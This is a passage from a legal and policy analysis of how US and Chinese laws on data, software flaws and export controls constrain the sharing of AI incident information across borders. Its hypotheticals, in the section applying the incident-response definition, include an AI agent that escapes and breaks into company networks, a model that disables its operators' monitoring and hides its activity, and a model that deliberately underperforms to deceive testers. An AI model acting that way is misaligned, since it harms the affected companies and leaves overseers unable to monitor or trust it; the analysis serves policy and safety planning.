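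A company that unlawfully sends important data abroad can, in serious cases, be fined up to 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million). Regulators also enforce the rules on personal data. According to Cory, they penalized Dior in September 2025 for sending personal information to its French parent company without approval.

### Article 36 and foreign authorities

Article 36 of the Data Security Law bars organizations and individuals in China from giving any data stored in mainland China, however harmless, to foreign "justice or law enforcement institutions" without approval from the competent Chinese authorities. A company that breaks this rule can be fined up to 5 million yuan and lose its business license if the consequences are serious. The employees responsible can be fined up to 500,000 yuan.

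Chinese lawyers list Article 36 under "blocking statutes" in Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025). Such laws stop companies from complying with foreign legal demands without their own government's consent. The article's first sentence deals with foreign requests, but the ban in its second sentence isn't limited to them. A laboratory therefore needs approval to volunteer its logs to the FBI, just as it would to hand them over under a subpoena.

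The law doesn't define "law enforcement institution". China Daily's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) translates the term as "authorities", which is no more precise. Shortly before the law took effect, Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021) predicted that Beijing would issue more detailed guidance. Without a definition, whether a recipient counts as a law enforcement institution depends mainly on its powers.

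The article probably doesn't cover a foreign AI safety institute that only does research and testing. Britain's AI Security Institute can't prosecute or fine anyone. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, can't either, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which investigates and punishes export violations. A cautious Chinese lawyer might treat the whole department as one institution, and would also ask whether the center could pass the logs to the department's enforcement staff.

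A foreign regulator is more likely to count as a law enforcement agency. The Chinese term for law enforcement, *zhifa*, covers administrative agencies that inspect and fine companies as well as the police. A Chinese laboratory would therefore probably need approval before sending logs to a foreign agency with such powers, even if the agency only wants to understand what went wrong.

The AI incident channel would connect governments, so its legal status depends on which agencies send and receive the notices. SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026) described the American proposal as a "notification mechanism" for incidents that could affect national security. Receiving warnings isn't the same as gathering evidence, but the Treasury, which made the proposal, also enforces sanctions. If the laboratory reports to a Chinese ministry and the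 ministry sends the notice, the laboratory itself hasn't given anything to a foreign body. The ministry's decision to send the notice may also serve as the approval if the ministry is a competent authority, but Article 36 doesn't name the competent authorities.

The laboratory can avoid most of these questions by notifying an American company directly, because an ordinary company isn't a law enforcement institution. The company can also give the FBI its own server logs, which were never stored in China. It is less clear whether the laboratory would break the rule by sending its logs to a company that has already promised to forward them to the FBI.

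Another criticism of Article 36, from Cory, is that companies need permission to share data with foreign authorities, while no independent court can limit Chinese agencies' own access to the same data. Chinese authorities can therefore read an entire incident notice while deciding how much of it a company may share with US authorities.

### The 2021 rules on software flaws

Three Chinese agencies issued rules on software vulnerabilities in July 2021, and the rules took effect that September. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, still list them as current law. Scott, Brackett and colleagues (2022), in *Dragon tails*, reproduce the full text in machine translation. Four of the provisions matter most here:

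- A company that provides a network product, which can be hardware or software, must report a flaw in it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. If the flaw is in a component from another company, it must also tell that company immediately.
- Other people and organizations that find flaws are encouraged, but not required, to report them to the government.
- Those who look for flaws may not publish them before the maker offers a fix, unless they consult the maker and the authorities agree.
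- They may not give an undisclosed flaw to any overseas organization or individual except the product's maker.

Commentators disagree about who must report software flaws to the Chinese government. Schneier (2021), in *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits*, wrote that anyone in China who finds a flaw must report it. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, say the duty also covers flaws in products that a company only uses. The text of the rules supports a narrower reading, that only the product's provider has to report. But a company that misreads the rules is accountable to the ministry, so it has good reason to report every flaw.

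Schneier also noted that the rules leave researchers free to tell a foreign maker about a flaw in its product. That exception is valuable but too narrow for an incident. If the escaped agent used an unpatched flaw in an American file-transfer program (item C), the laboratory may send the details to the program's maker, but until the flaw is public it may not send them to the American company that the agent attacked or to a British safety institute.

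The Chinese laboratory may email the maker about the flaw but may not post it publicly. The EAR create almost the reverse problem, because they restrict a private email more than a public post.

The rules might even restrict an explanation of how the laboratory's own safeguards failed (item D). Chinese authorities already track flaws in AI products. On April 2, 2026, a state vulnerability database reported a surge of them over ten days, according to Trivium China's *China's vulnerability database flags surge in AI security flaws* (2026). If a way around the agent's safeguards counts as a flaw in a network product, the laboratory, as the product's maker, has two days to report it and probably can't explain it to a foreign institute before disclosing it publicly. The laboratory should have less difficulty sharing a general statement that the monitoring failed.

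### Where the reports go

The ministry's platform passes each report to the police and to CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency center. According to Cary and Del Rosso, the center runs its own database, whose partners include the Beijing office of a Ministry of State Security bureau and a contractor for the Chinese military. These partners are supposed to use the reports for defense, but the same details could help them break into unpatched systems.

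American agencies also sometimes keep software flaws secret for their own operations, after a formal review. The main difference from China is that the United States has no general rule requiring companies to report unpatched flaws to the government.

The Chinese system may also be better at collecting flaws than at fixing them. InternetUA's *ШІ змінює правила кібербезпеки* (2026) summarizes the journalist Chang Che's argument for this view. In August 2026, researchers used an OpenAI model to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use. A week after the flaw became public, American operators had patched more than a quarter of their exposed services, while Chinese operators had patched only 4%. One flaw is weak evidence, and slow patching can have many causes. Still, an American who reports a flaw to the Chinese government can't assume that Chinese users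 will soon be safe.

### Alibaba Cloud and Log4j

The best-known case began less than three months after the rules took effect. On November 24, 2021, Chen Zhaojun, a security researcher at Alibaba Cloud, privately reported a severe flaw in Log4j to the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers maintain it. Log4j is a free component that programs use to keep logs. By one estimate, a tenth of all digital systems were vulnerable. Chen wrote to the foundation again by December 9 to warn that people were already discussing the flaw online.

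Chen had acted properly by the usual standards of security research. But the ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from a partnership for sharing threat information for six months because the company hadn't promptly reported the flaw to it. Just Security's *Empowering Security Researchers Will Improve Global Cybersecurity* notes that the ministry seems to have learned of the flaw about two weeks after Apache did, and that it is unclear who told the ministry.

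The legal basis for the suspension is also unclear. Scott and colleagues report that the ministry may have relied on the 2021 rules or on a clause in the partnership contract, and an anonymous source told them the contract was more likely. As far as anyone knows, the ministry did not object to Apache receiving the report. The rules allow disclosure to the maker, and Alibaba Cloud's offense was failing to report to the ministry. A Chinese laboratory could avoid the same trouble by reporting to the ministry and the maker at the same time.

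Scott and colleagues found that the rules somewhat discouraged Chinese researchers from reporting flaws abroad, but the effect was smaller and less consistent than the team had expected. They studied about 24,100 records from Apple, Microsoft, Red Hat, VMware and F5 that credit the people who found flaws. Missing credits and inconsistent spellings of company names in these records could hide a real decline. According to Cary and Del Rosso, the same study found that adding particular companies to the US Entity List significantly reduced their reports.

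### What Microsoft stopped sharing

Microsoft gives security companies early details of flaws in its products through the Microsoft Active Protections Program, so they can protect their customers. About a dozen Chinese companies were members in 2025. That summer, attackers broke into dozens of government agencies and corporations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software.

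The timing made Microsoft suspect a leak. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* reports that members received notices about the flaw on June 24, July 3 and July 7. The first known attempts to exploit it also came on July 7, and Microsoft attributed some of them to two groups of Chinese state hackers. The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't prove that a member passed the details on. A researcher had demonstrated the flaw at a hacking contest in May, so others knew it existed.

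Microsoft restricted the program in July and confirmed the change in August. A spokesman told Bloomberg that the limit applied in countries where companies must "report vulnerabilities to their governments" (*Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws*, 2025). Members there no longer receive sample attack code. Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here* reports that they instead get a more general description, and only when Microsoft releases the patch.

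The restriction is based on a member's country, whether or not the member has leaked anything. Even an honest Chinese security company may have to tell the ministry what it learns, and Microsoft can't control where the information goes after that. FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025) presents the decision as a response to China's repeated use of flaws in Microsoft products against others. That is a reasonable ground for caution, but the restriction leaves customers of Chinese security companies without the head start the program used to give them.

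An American developer faces the same decision when its agent has used an unpatched flaw against a Shanghai hosting firm. Even if the EAR allow the developer to send the details, it can expect the firm to report them to the ministry and the ministry to forward them to the police. Chinese police count as a military end user under the EAR, so for some listed items this could also create a license problem. Linklaters' *US China tech between an IT rock and a hard place* describes a similar problem for the Chinese subsidiaries of American companies, which risk breaking US export rules if they report a flaw to the Chinese government and being fined in China if they don't.

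### Incident reports to the Chinese government

China's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on November 1, 2025. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, a network operator must report a "relatively major" incident within four hours of discovering it, send a full report within 72 hours and submit an analysis within 30 days of resolving it. An incident meets this threshold if, for example, it causes a direct loss of more than 5 million yuan or leaks the personal information of at least a million people.

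The measures appear to cover only incidents inside China. A Chinese AI agent that harmed only American companies might not trigger a report, unless its escape from the laboratory's network counted as an incident. Reporting to Beijing doesn't give the laboratory permission to tell anyone abroad, but the measures don't forbid it. They mainly affect timing, because officials may learn of a serious incident and start giving instructions before the laboratory has finished writing its notice.

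Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law also took effect in January 2026. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026) translates the amended text, under which anyone who publishes information on flaws or intrusions in breach of national rules can be fined up to 1 million yuan in serious cases, or more if the publication causes severe harm. Another amendment lets the authorities freeze assets or impose other sanctions over any foreign conduct that seriously endangers China's networks. Previously, the conduct had to harm critical infrastructure. The change could discourage notices from the United States, because an American developer that admits its agent entered Chinese servers may be supplying evidence for such a sanction.

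### Trade secrets and technology exports

Desmarais, in *New trade secret rules*, reports that trade-secret rules in force since June 2026 expressly cover algorithms, data and computer code that are confidential and commercially valuable. The rules also call for access controls and detailed logs when companies work with partners abroad, and the market regulator can fine violators up to 5 million yuan. They protect the company that owns the secret, so a laboratory can still choose to explain its own safeguards to an American company, but it may need the consent of any customer or supplier whose secrets appear in the file.

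China's controls on technology exports may soon matter more. On October 16, 2026, the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalog of banned and restricted exports. SecurityLab's *Великая китайская нейростена* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of technology for AI that writes and alters malware on its own. The draft would also require a license for technology that uses AI to search for software flaws automatically, and restrict some models with at least 2 trillion parameters. An agent trained for hacking could fall under several of these entries.

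No final version appears to have followed by early December, but an interim rule already requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies before transferring them. The rule covers sales of intellectual property, licensing deals and transfers of control to a foreign owner. Explaining without charge why a safeguard failed doesn't obviously fit any of these. Sharing training details (item E) comes closer to fitting, particularly if the laboratory does so in a joint research project.

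The ministries treat remote access differently than the US Commerce Department did in its June order against Anthropic. According to SecurityLab, under official guidance on the draft, offering a model through a website, app or programming interface isn't an export of the technology. Running a restricted model on servers abroad may require a license. Technology already public through research papers or open-source code would be exempt, which should cover weights the laboratory has already published.

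China also has a control list for dual-use goods and technology, which could apply to hazardous transcripts (item F). The list covers some biological, nuclear and cryptographic items, and the Ministry of Commerce issues the licenses. A passage about nuclear weapons might be a state secret as well.

### Items B to G in both directions

The table compares a private Chinese laboratory writing to an American victim with an American developer writing to an unlisted Chinese victim. Neither sender has done secret work for its government, and neither recipient is a law enforcement body.

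| Item | Chinese laboratory to American company | US developer to Chinese company |
|---|---|---|
| B: traces and fix | Usually free; assessment needed if the logs contain important data | Usually no license |
| C: unpatched flaw | Details only to the program's maker until the flaw is public | Probably no license if the recipient is responsible for the remedy |
| D: safeguard failure | General account usually free; exact details may count as an undisclosed flaw | Usually no license; uncertain for a hacking agent |
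| E: scores and training | Scores probably free; training details may need registration | Scores probably free; training details usually need no license |
| F: hazardous transcript | License for some passages; nuclear-weapons content may be secret | License for some passages; nuclear-weapons content may be Restricted Data |
| G: weights or access | Access and published weights probably free; unpublished weights may need registration | Probably no license for either, unless BIS sends a letter |

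The two columns differ most on item C, but the Chinese laboratory has a lawful way around the restriction. It can tell the program's American maker, which can then warn its customers, including the company that the agent attacked. This takes longer and works only if the maker reads its security mail. If nobody maintains the program any more, the laboratory may be able to do little more than advise the American company to disconnect the program.

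## Export permissions that an incident notice could use today

A US developer whose notice contains controlled information can publish the information, rely on a standing permission or apply for a license. Publishing an unpatched flaw or a hazardous transcript would usually do more harm than good. The developer can use a standing permission immediately, because it decides for itself whether the notice meets the conditions, but each permission covers only certain information or recipients. A license can cover almost anything, but BIS took an average of 62 days to process an application in 2025.

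Two of the permissions below are license exceptions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exceptions* defines these as authorizations to export, under stated conditions, items that would otherwise need a license because they are on the control list. License exceptions rarely help with a listed recipient such as Zhipu, and they don't cover military data under the ITAR or classified information, which has its own emergency clause.

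### When a US agency sends the notice

eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* contains License Exception GOV, which covers various transfers by and to governments. A US agency may export items without a license for its own official use, or to carry out a US program with foreign governments. The program must be "authorized by law", and the president must have some other means of controlling it. This part of the exception doesn't exclude exports to China. It also doesn't override other laws, so an agency can't use it to release Restricted Data.

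A warning to Beijing fits the second purpose better than the first, because the Chinese government would use the information. The AI incident channel could count as a program with a foreign government once it operates. But the channel is based on an announcement by two presidents, and the exception doesn't explain what "authorized by law" requires. BIS has determined that agreements NASA makes under the Space Act meet the test, but it doesn't appear to have made a similar determination about the incident channel.

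The exception is harder to use when the information comes from a developer. An agency can't rely on it when acting as a "transmittal agent" for someone outside the government, whether for convenience or to meet security requirements. If a developer gives the Commerce Department a controlled account of its safeguard failure and asks officials to forward it to Beijing, the developer still needs its own authorization. If officials instead request the account, analyze it and decide what to tell China, the notice is more plausibly the government's own. The regulation contains no test to separate these cases, even though the incident channel will probably depend on what developers report.

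A developer can also export on an agency's behalf, but only if the arrangement with the foreign government is already in operation and the developer has a contract with the agency. The agency's head or a designee must also authorize the transfer in writing and specify the items, the recipients and any restrictions. This permission excludes items controlled because of chemical or biological weapons, so it can't cover the pathogen passages in item F.

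Another provision could be faster. It authorizes exports under an official written request or directive from an agency of the Defense Department or the Energy Department, and its own text requires no contract and excludes no biological items. Since the NSA is part of the Defense Department, a letter from the NSA might let a developer send controlled details to a Chinese victim the same day. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation works more closely with developers, but it is part of the Commerce Department, so it couldn't issue such a letter. BIS might interpret the provision more narrowly, and there is no public sign that anyone has used it for an AI incident.

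GOV also covers many items sent to "cooperating governments", which include Britain but not China, for their official use. It excludes much of what an incident file might contain, including intrusion tools, many encryption items and anything controlled for nuclear nonproliferation reasons.

### How researchers won an exclusion for incident response

The export permission most relevant to an incident involving an escaped agent exists because security researchers objected to an earlier draft of the rules. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use items, agreed to control systems that deliver or direct intrusion software, and the technology for developing such software.

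The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2015) proposed matching US rules, which would have required exporters to submit a letter explaining the technical capabilities of their cybersecurity items. BIS received almost 300 comments. Its *Information Security Controls* (2021) groups them into three complaints: that the controls were too broad and technically inaccurate, that they burdened legitimate transactions, and that they could "cripple legitimate cybersecurity research". The Export Compliance Training Institute describes the fear that the wording would discourage "white hat" researchers, who look for flaws so they can be fixed. A researcher often has to explain how to exploit a flaw in order to explain it to the foreign company that has to fix it.

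The United States dropped the proposal and renegotiated with the other Wassenaar countries. In December 2017 the group published three changes. They limited the controls on tools more clearly to those that command and control intrusion software, exempted basic software updates, and excluded technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response.

BIS issued US rules based on the new text in October 2021, and they took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the first international agreement. American researchers were not subject to the broad version in the meantime, because BIS had never adopted it.

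BIS made further changes in May 2022 but refused to widen the two definitions. One commenter had pointed out that researchers share information about flaws without having a particular repair in mind, and another wanted the exclusion to cover preventing incidents. BIS replied in the final rule (Federal Register, 2022) that many of the activities they mentioned, such as describing attackers' techniques, were already outside the controls. It also kept a license requirement for people acting on behalf of certain foreign governments, although one company warned that checking for government ties would discourage cross-border cooperation.

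### Explanations and tools

The 2022 rules treat an explanation of an attack more leniently than a tool for carrying one out.

A note to the control-list entry excludes technology, including explanations, that the sender shares for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. BIS wrote in 2021 that this exclusion applies "regardless of the type of end user". A Chinese ministry that coordinates the repairs can therefore receive the same analysis as a private company. The excluded information would probably be classified as EAR99.

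Controlled tools need a separate permission, License Exception ACE. The August 2026 text of eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* lets a developer send such tools to a private Chinese company for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. The developer can also send most of them to Chinese banks, insurers, civil hospitals and subsidiaries of US companies for other legitimate purposes. It can't use ACE to send them to Chinese government bodies, even during an incident.

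Under ACE, "government" includes state research institutes, people acting on a government's behalf, and telephone and internet companies in which a government owns at least 25% of the voting shares. It excludes banks and civil medical institutions. A state hospital in Guangzhou could therefore receive a tool that replays the agent's attack to test a repair, but the city's health department could not.

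The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) resolve several doubts about items B and C. These entries do not control alerting network owners that someone may have broken in, naming a vulnerable product, describing an attacker's methods, or sharing attack code, though the ITAR may apply to military attack code. They do control tools that generate, deliver or direct attack code, and the technology for developing it. BIS's examples of people responsible for a remedy include network administrators, incident response teams and software developers, so the hosting firm in Shanghai should qualify.

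In one of BIS's examples, an American security professional plans to train a company's incident responders in a country such as China, and learns that government officials will attend. BIS says the company's own staff may receive controlled items under ACE, but the officials' presence creates a license requirement. A developer that expects a ministry official to join its video call with the hosting firm should likewise avoid showing controlled tools on the call.

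It could still help by running a testing tool from a server in the United States, with the firm's consent, because BIS says this isn't an export. Installing the tool on the firm's network could be an export.

ACE also covers deemed exports to Chinese nationals who are not acting for a government, so the Chinese engineer on the San Francisco response team can probably work with controlled intrusion tools without an individual license.

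ACE doesn't apply if the sender knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to interfere with computer systems without permission. General unease about China's reporting rules probably doesn't meet that standard, but evidence that the receiving company had leaked an earlier tool to hackers might.

### Three AI incidents under the definition

The EAR define cyber incident response as "exchanging necessary information on a cybersecurity incident" with the people or organizations responsible for carrying out or coordinating the remedy. The purpose of the exchange must be to address that incident. The Bureau of Industry and Security's list of definitions doesn't include "cybersecurity incident", so the term presumably has its ordinary meaning.

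**An AI agent breaks into companies' networks.** The exclusion fits this case, because a break-in is a cybersecurity incident whether a person or a model did it, and the companies' security staff are responsible for the repairs. They need to know the route the agent took and the flaw it used. They may also need to know how it hides, so that they can tell whether it has gone. The developer would find it harder to argue that they need to know how the agent was trained. A Chinese AI laboratory that was not attacked but wants to avoid the same mistake isn't repairing anything, so the exclusion wouldn't cover a notice to it.

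**A model evades its operators without breaching any outside system.** It might switch off the monitoring software on the developer's own servers and hide what it is doing. This could be a cybersecurity incident inside the company, and the developer could discuss it with the software's foreign maker, which would have a flaw to fix. But a foreign government or rival laboratory would have nothing to fix, even though it may run similar models and urgently want to know. If the model only deceives its testers by deliberately answering badly, it may not have breached any computer security.

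This gap matters little for most accounts of a model deceiving its operators. The exclusion removes information from the entry for intrusion technology, and those accounts wouldn't fall under that entry anyway. They would usually be classified as EAR99. The developer would need the exclusion mainly if its explanation also included enough detail for a reader to build an agent that breaks into computers.

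**A model helps someone make a biological weapon.** The exclusion doesn't fit this case, because nobody has attacked a computer system. Health officials, police and biologists need the warning so they can find the person and treat or protect the public. Calling the failed safeguard a "vulnerability" would help little, because the exclusion doesn't affect the separate entry for pathogen technology. The same limit applies if an agent steals a controlled method from a laboratory's server. The developer can explain the break-in to the laboratory's security staff, but sending the stolen method to a foreign expert may still require a license.

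The exclusion is therefore based on emergencies in which someone repairs a computer. It suits the hypothetical agent well but not AI incidents in general.

### Standards bodies

The EAR also exclude some technology that people release while developing a standard, if they intend to publish the result. Huawei's listing in 2019 left American companies unsure what they could say in technical meetings that Huawei attended. BIS responded in 2020 by allowing certain releases to Huawei in standards bodies. It extended the permission to other listed organizations in 2022 and widened it again in 2024.

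The exclusion covers EAR99 technology and some lightly controlled or encryption-related technology. Unlike most permissions, it can apply to a listed organization. Engineers from an American developer and Zhipu could probably discuss an unpublished method for testing safeguards, as long as the discussion served a standard they meant to publish. They would need a license to exchange the same EAR99 details by private email for some other purpose.

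The permission for standards work doesn't cover a warning to one victim, even if the sender calls it standards work. It is more useful before an incident, when the two countries' engineers could agree on a format for notices, a severity scale or a method for checking logs. A later message could then be short and contain less technical explanation.

### Ordinary licenses and advance licenses

If no standing permission applies, the developer has to seek a license. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the bureau has nine days to decide or to refer the application to other departments, which then have 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, the dispute can go through three higher bodies and finally to the president.

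The whole process should end, or reach the president, within 90 days. But time doesn't count while the applicant answers questions, while officials check the recipient's reliability, or while they seek assurances from its government. The last two steps could be slow in China.

If the developer only wants to know how to classify a document, BIS is supposed to answer within 14 days. An advisory opinion should take no more than 30 days.

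The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Processing took an average of 62 days, compared with 60 in 2024 and 38 in 2023. BIS calls the current speed expeditious and notes that a 43-day government shutdown slowed its work.

Exporters report much longer waits. In CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey from early 2026, 56% of respondents said their average wait was more than 180 days. The median was 210 days for companies that listed China as a main market and 135 days for the others. Respondents also complained of especially long delays for deemed exports, which could also slow a response team with foreign members.

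The survey had only 31 substantive responses, about two-thirds of them from the semiconductor industry, and companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer. But the official average covers only applications that BIS has processed, so it leaves out those still waiting. The US-China Business Council (2026) found applications that had been pending for one to two years. In a July letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren cited reports that BIS was holding routine applications indefinitely.

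Allies don't necessarily get faster answers. In the first half of 2025, licenses to export chips to countries such as Britain, Canada and Japan took an average of 76 days, according to industry data in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. None of these figures covers applications to share incident information, which may be too rare for a meaningful average.

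A House bill introduced in April 2026 would direct BIS to decide within 90 days, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats. That would help chip exporters, but an incident notice would be of little use after a 90-day wait.

A developer can avoid much of the delay by applying for a license before an incident occurs. Licenses normally last four years, and BIS will generally approve a longer period for a multiyear project. A license also covers the recipient's permanent and regular foreign employees, unless its conditions restrict this. A developer could therefore seek a license now to share defined kinds of biological test results with the UK AI Security Institute.

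The license covers only the technology, purposes and recipients in the application, and BIS can revoke it without notice. A standing license for a listed Chinese laboratory is unrealistic, because BIS granted only 16 new licenses for companies on the Entity List in the last nine months of 2025 and reserved them for unusual situations, such as winding down operations in sanctioned countries. The permanent exception for certain warnings about flaws covers Huawei but not other listed laboratories.

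### Emergency processing

An applicant can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to treat an application as an emergency. Under *Applications (classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation*, BIS will speed up its own review, and try to speed up other agencies' reviews, if it finds "in its sole judgement" that circumstances justify it. The rule sets no deadline, and BIS doesn't appear to publish how long emergency applications take. An emergency license expires by the end of the month after the one in which BIS issues it, which should be enough time for a warning but perhaps not for a long investigation.

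The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reports that BIS gives priority to license applications urgently needed to protect national security and the safety of life and property. BIS's example is support for military operations by the United States and its allies. An application to share details of an agent interfering with hospital equipment should qualify on safety of life. If the agent were copying a company's files, the application might qualify on safety of property, but the developer would have to persuade an official that property in Shanghai deserves priority.

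An older trade commentary, FreightWaves' *Patience tried by export license backlog*, adds that the foreign recipient must supply a statement of urgency. If BIS still asks for one, the developer has to contact the affected hospital before it can get permission to explain the problem. The developer can send the facts in item A without a license, and these may be enough for the hospital to write the statement.

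A sender that needs a license must get it before sending the controlled details, because BIS doesn't accept applications for exports that have already happened. One that has already sent them without a license must write to the agency's enforcement office and explain why it had none.

### Where the permissions run out

In the table's scenario, the developer writes directly to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, or to the private Chinese hosting firm whose server the agent entered. The firm is not on the Entity List, and BIS has sent no is-informed letter. A "hacking agent" here means an agent that falls under the entries for intrusion tools.

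| Item | British institute | Chinese hosting firm | Remaining gap and its cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: bare facts | No permission needed | No permission needed | None |
| B: traces and fix | Usually none needed; ACE for a controlled tool | The same, if the tool is for the repair | None |
| C: unpatched flaw | ACE | Exclusion for explanations; ACE for tools | Recipient: ACE doesn't let Chinese officials receive the tools |
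| D: safeguard failure | Usually none needed; ACE for a hacking agent | Usually none needed; for a hacking agent, only what the repair requires | Content: lessons that go beyond the repair |
| E: scores and training | Usually none needed; ACE for a hacking agent's training details | Scores free; license probably needed for a hacking agent's training details | Content, then delay |
| F: hazardous transcripts | Most pathogen methods free; license for two toxins | License for controlled pathogen methods | Content, then delay; military and nuclear passages need other approvals |
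| G: weights or access | Usually none needed; ACE for a hacking agent's weights | Access probably free; license probably needed for a hacking agent's weights | Content, then delay |

If a Chinese ministry is coordinating the repair, the developer can send it an explanation of the flaw but not a controlled tool. A US agency might be able to send the tool under License Exception GOV. If the hosting firm is on the Entity List, the permissions cover less, because the restriction depends on who the recipient is rather than on what is sent.

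An advance license could close most of the British gaps in item F that fall under the EAR. It would help much less with the Chinese firm, because the developer may not learn the firm's name until it reads the agent's logs.

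## Proposed legal changes for emergency sharing

Existing export permissions give a US developer no quick way to fully explain how a hacking agent's safeguards failed, share controlled passages from a biological transcript, or send unpublished repair instructions to a listed company. Researchers and companies have proposed changes that could help, but most of these proposals were written for safety testing or diplomacy. Neither government appears to have proposed a permission specifically for incident notices.

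The case for a special permission has four premises:

1. A useful warning needs more than the bare facts.
2. The law restricts the details that a useful warning needs.
3. Approval to send those details comes too late.
4. Permission given in advance would prevent more harm than it causes.

If any of the first three is false, a new permission would achieve little. If the last is false, it would be dangerous.

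### How much a bare warning can do

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, calls for "timely notification of actionable information" to the right people. Whether information is actionable depends on what the recipient has to do. An article in Lawfare describes a hypothetical American autonomous system that malfunctions in the South China Sea. The US military might want to tell the Chinese military that the system's actions are unintended. That message contains no engineering details, and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) don't restrict it.

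If the main danger is that one side mistakes an accident for an attack, sharing the basic facts may be enough, provided that side believes them. A company that has to clean its servers needs more detail, but existing rules usually let it receive that detail unless it is on a restricted-party list.

The first two premises still hold for some recipients. A Chinese laboratory that runs a similar agent can't check its own monitoring system if it learns only that the American laboratory's system failed. Health officials in Guangzhou may need an unpublished method for destroying a pathogen. A listed company may need the same repair instructions that its unlisted neighbor can already receive. These cases justify permission to share particular details with particular recipients, but not a general exemption for "AI safety information", which would release far more than any of these recipients needs.

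### Law or political will?

Approval would probably come too late for an urgent notice, since even emergency applications have no deadline. But faster approval won't help if the other government doesn't respond. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, describe several such failures in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. American calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after US aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after US and Chinese military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. A separate defense line requires 48 hours' notice for a call. China left it unused during House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023.

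In ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, a veteran US diplomat warns that formally established mechanisms can go unused, a problem that a license exception would not have changed.

The two governments may also lack people who can handle a technical warning. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither has an institution that can test models and also has authority over national security and diplomacy. At a meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings commentary by MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), says the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

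These are good reasons to doubt that legal reform alone would make the AI incident channel work, but they are weaker for notices between companies. The hotlines failed when two governments were in a political dispute, but a hosting firm with an intruder on its servers has a strong reason to answer. When the security association FIRST suspended Huawei, the law stopped an exchange that both sides wanted. A new permission would probably help most if it covered developers and victims directly, not just the two governments.

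### Could the details help a rival?

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) explains why safety information is hard to separate from information that makes AI more capable. A test that measures how well a model hacks can also help train a model to hack. Research into a model's inner workings has occasionally led to more efficient designs. China might also use AI in riskier military roles if its systems were safer.

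RAND's historical example is the permissive action link, a device that prevents the unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. The United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union to reduce the risk of an accidental or rogue launch, but withheld it from Pakistan, partly for fear that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. RAND argues that even a few months' lead could matter, though Chinese researchers may discover most American safety methods anyway.

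The risk depends heavily on what the notice contains. Disclosing that a monitor did not cover network traffic would give the Chinese military very little, while sharing an unpublished set of hacking tests might give it a training tool. Limiting who receives a notice is a weaker safeguard than limiting what it contains, because a Chinese recipient may have to pass the details on to the authorities. A permission should therefore cover only details that the United States could accept reaching the Chinese military.

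### What if Beijing sends nothing back?

Elmgren and Koh acknowledge that China might demand concessions in return for taking part in a channel, as it has done before. They think the best protection is for each government to see the channel as useful to itself. They find some signs of this in China's 2025 emergency plan, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by an American AI-risk organization, quotes President Xi's call in 2026 for "early warning and emergency response systems". Both suggest real concern, but neither commits China to warning foreigners.

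The United States can benefit from notifying China of an incident even if China never does the same. If an American AI agent is disrupting a hospital in Shanghai, a quick explanation limits the damage and makes retaliation less likely. The United States gains much less from explaining a safeguard's design to a Chinese laboratory that the agent didn't attack, so it has more reason to insist on similar explanations in return.

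The fourth premise is therefore plausible for a narrow permission but doubtful for a broad one. Nobody can confidently weigh the risk that a missing detail causes harm against the risk that a shared one helps a rival, because there are too few known cases of either.

### Proposals to change export rules

Bloomfield and colleagues make the most developed legal proposals, which are meant to make biological safety testing easier. As a first step, they want BIS and the State Department to issue guidance that would:

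- confirm that genuine safety tests serve US national security
- explain which licenses testers can use, including ones that last several years
- guarantee response times for urgent applications
- confirm that a good-faith test doesn't violate the ban on helping to develop biological weapons

The agencies could do all this without relaxing any controls. Similar guidance on incidents would help developers that now have to guess whether a description of a failed safeguard is controlled technology.

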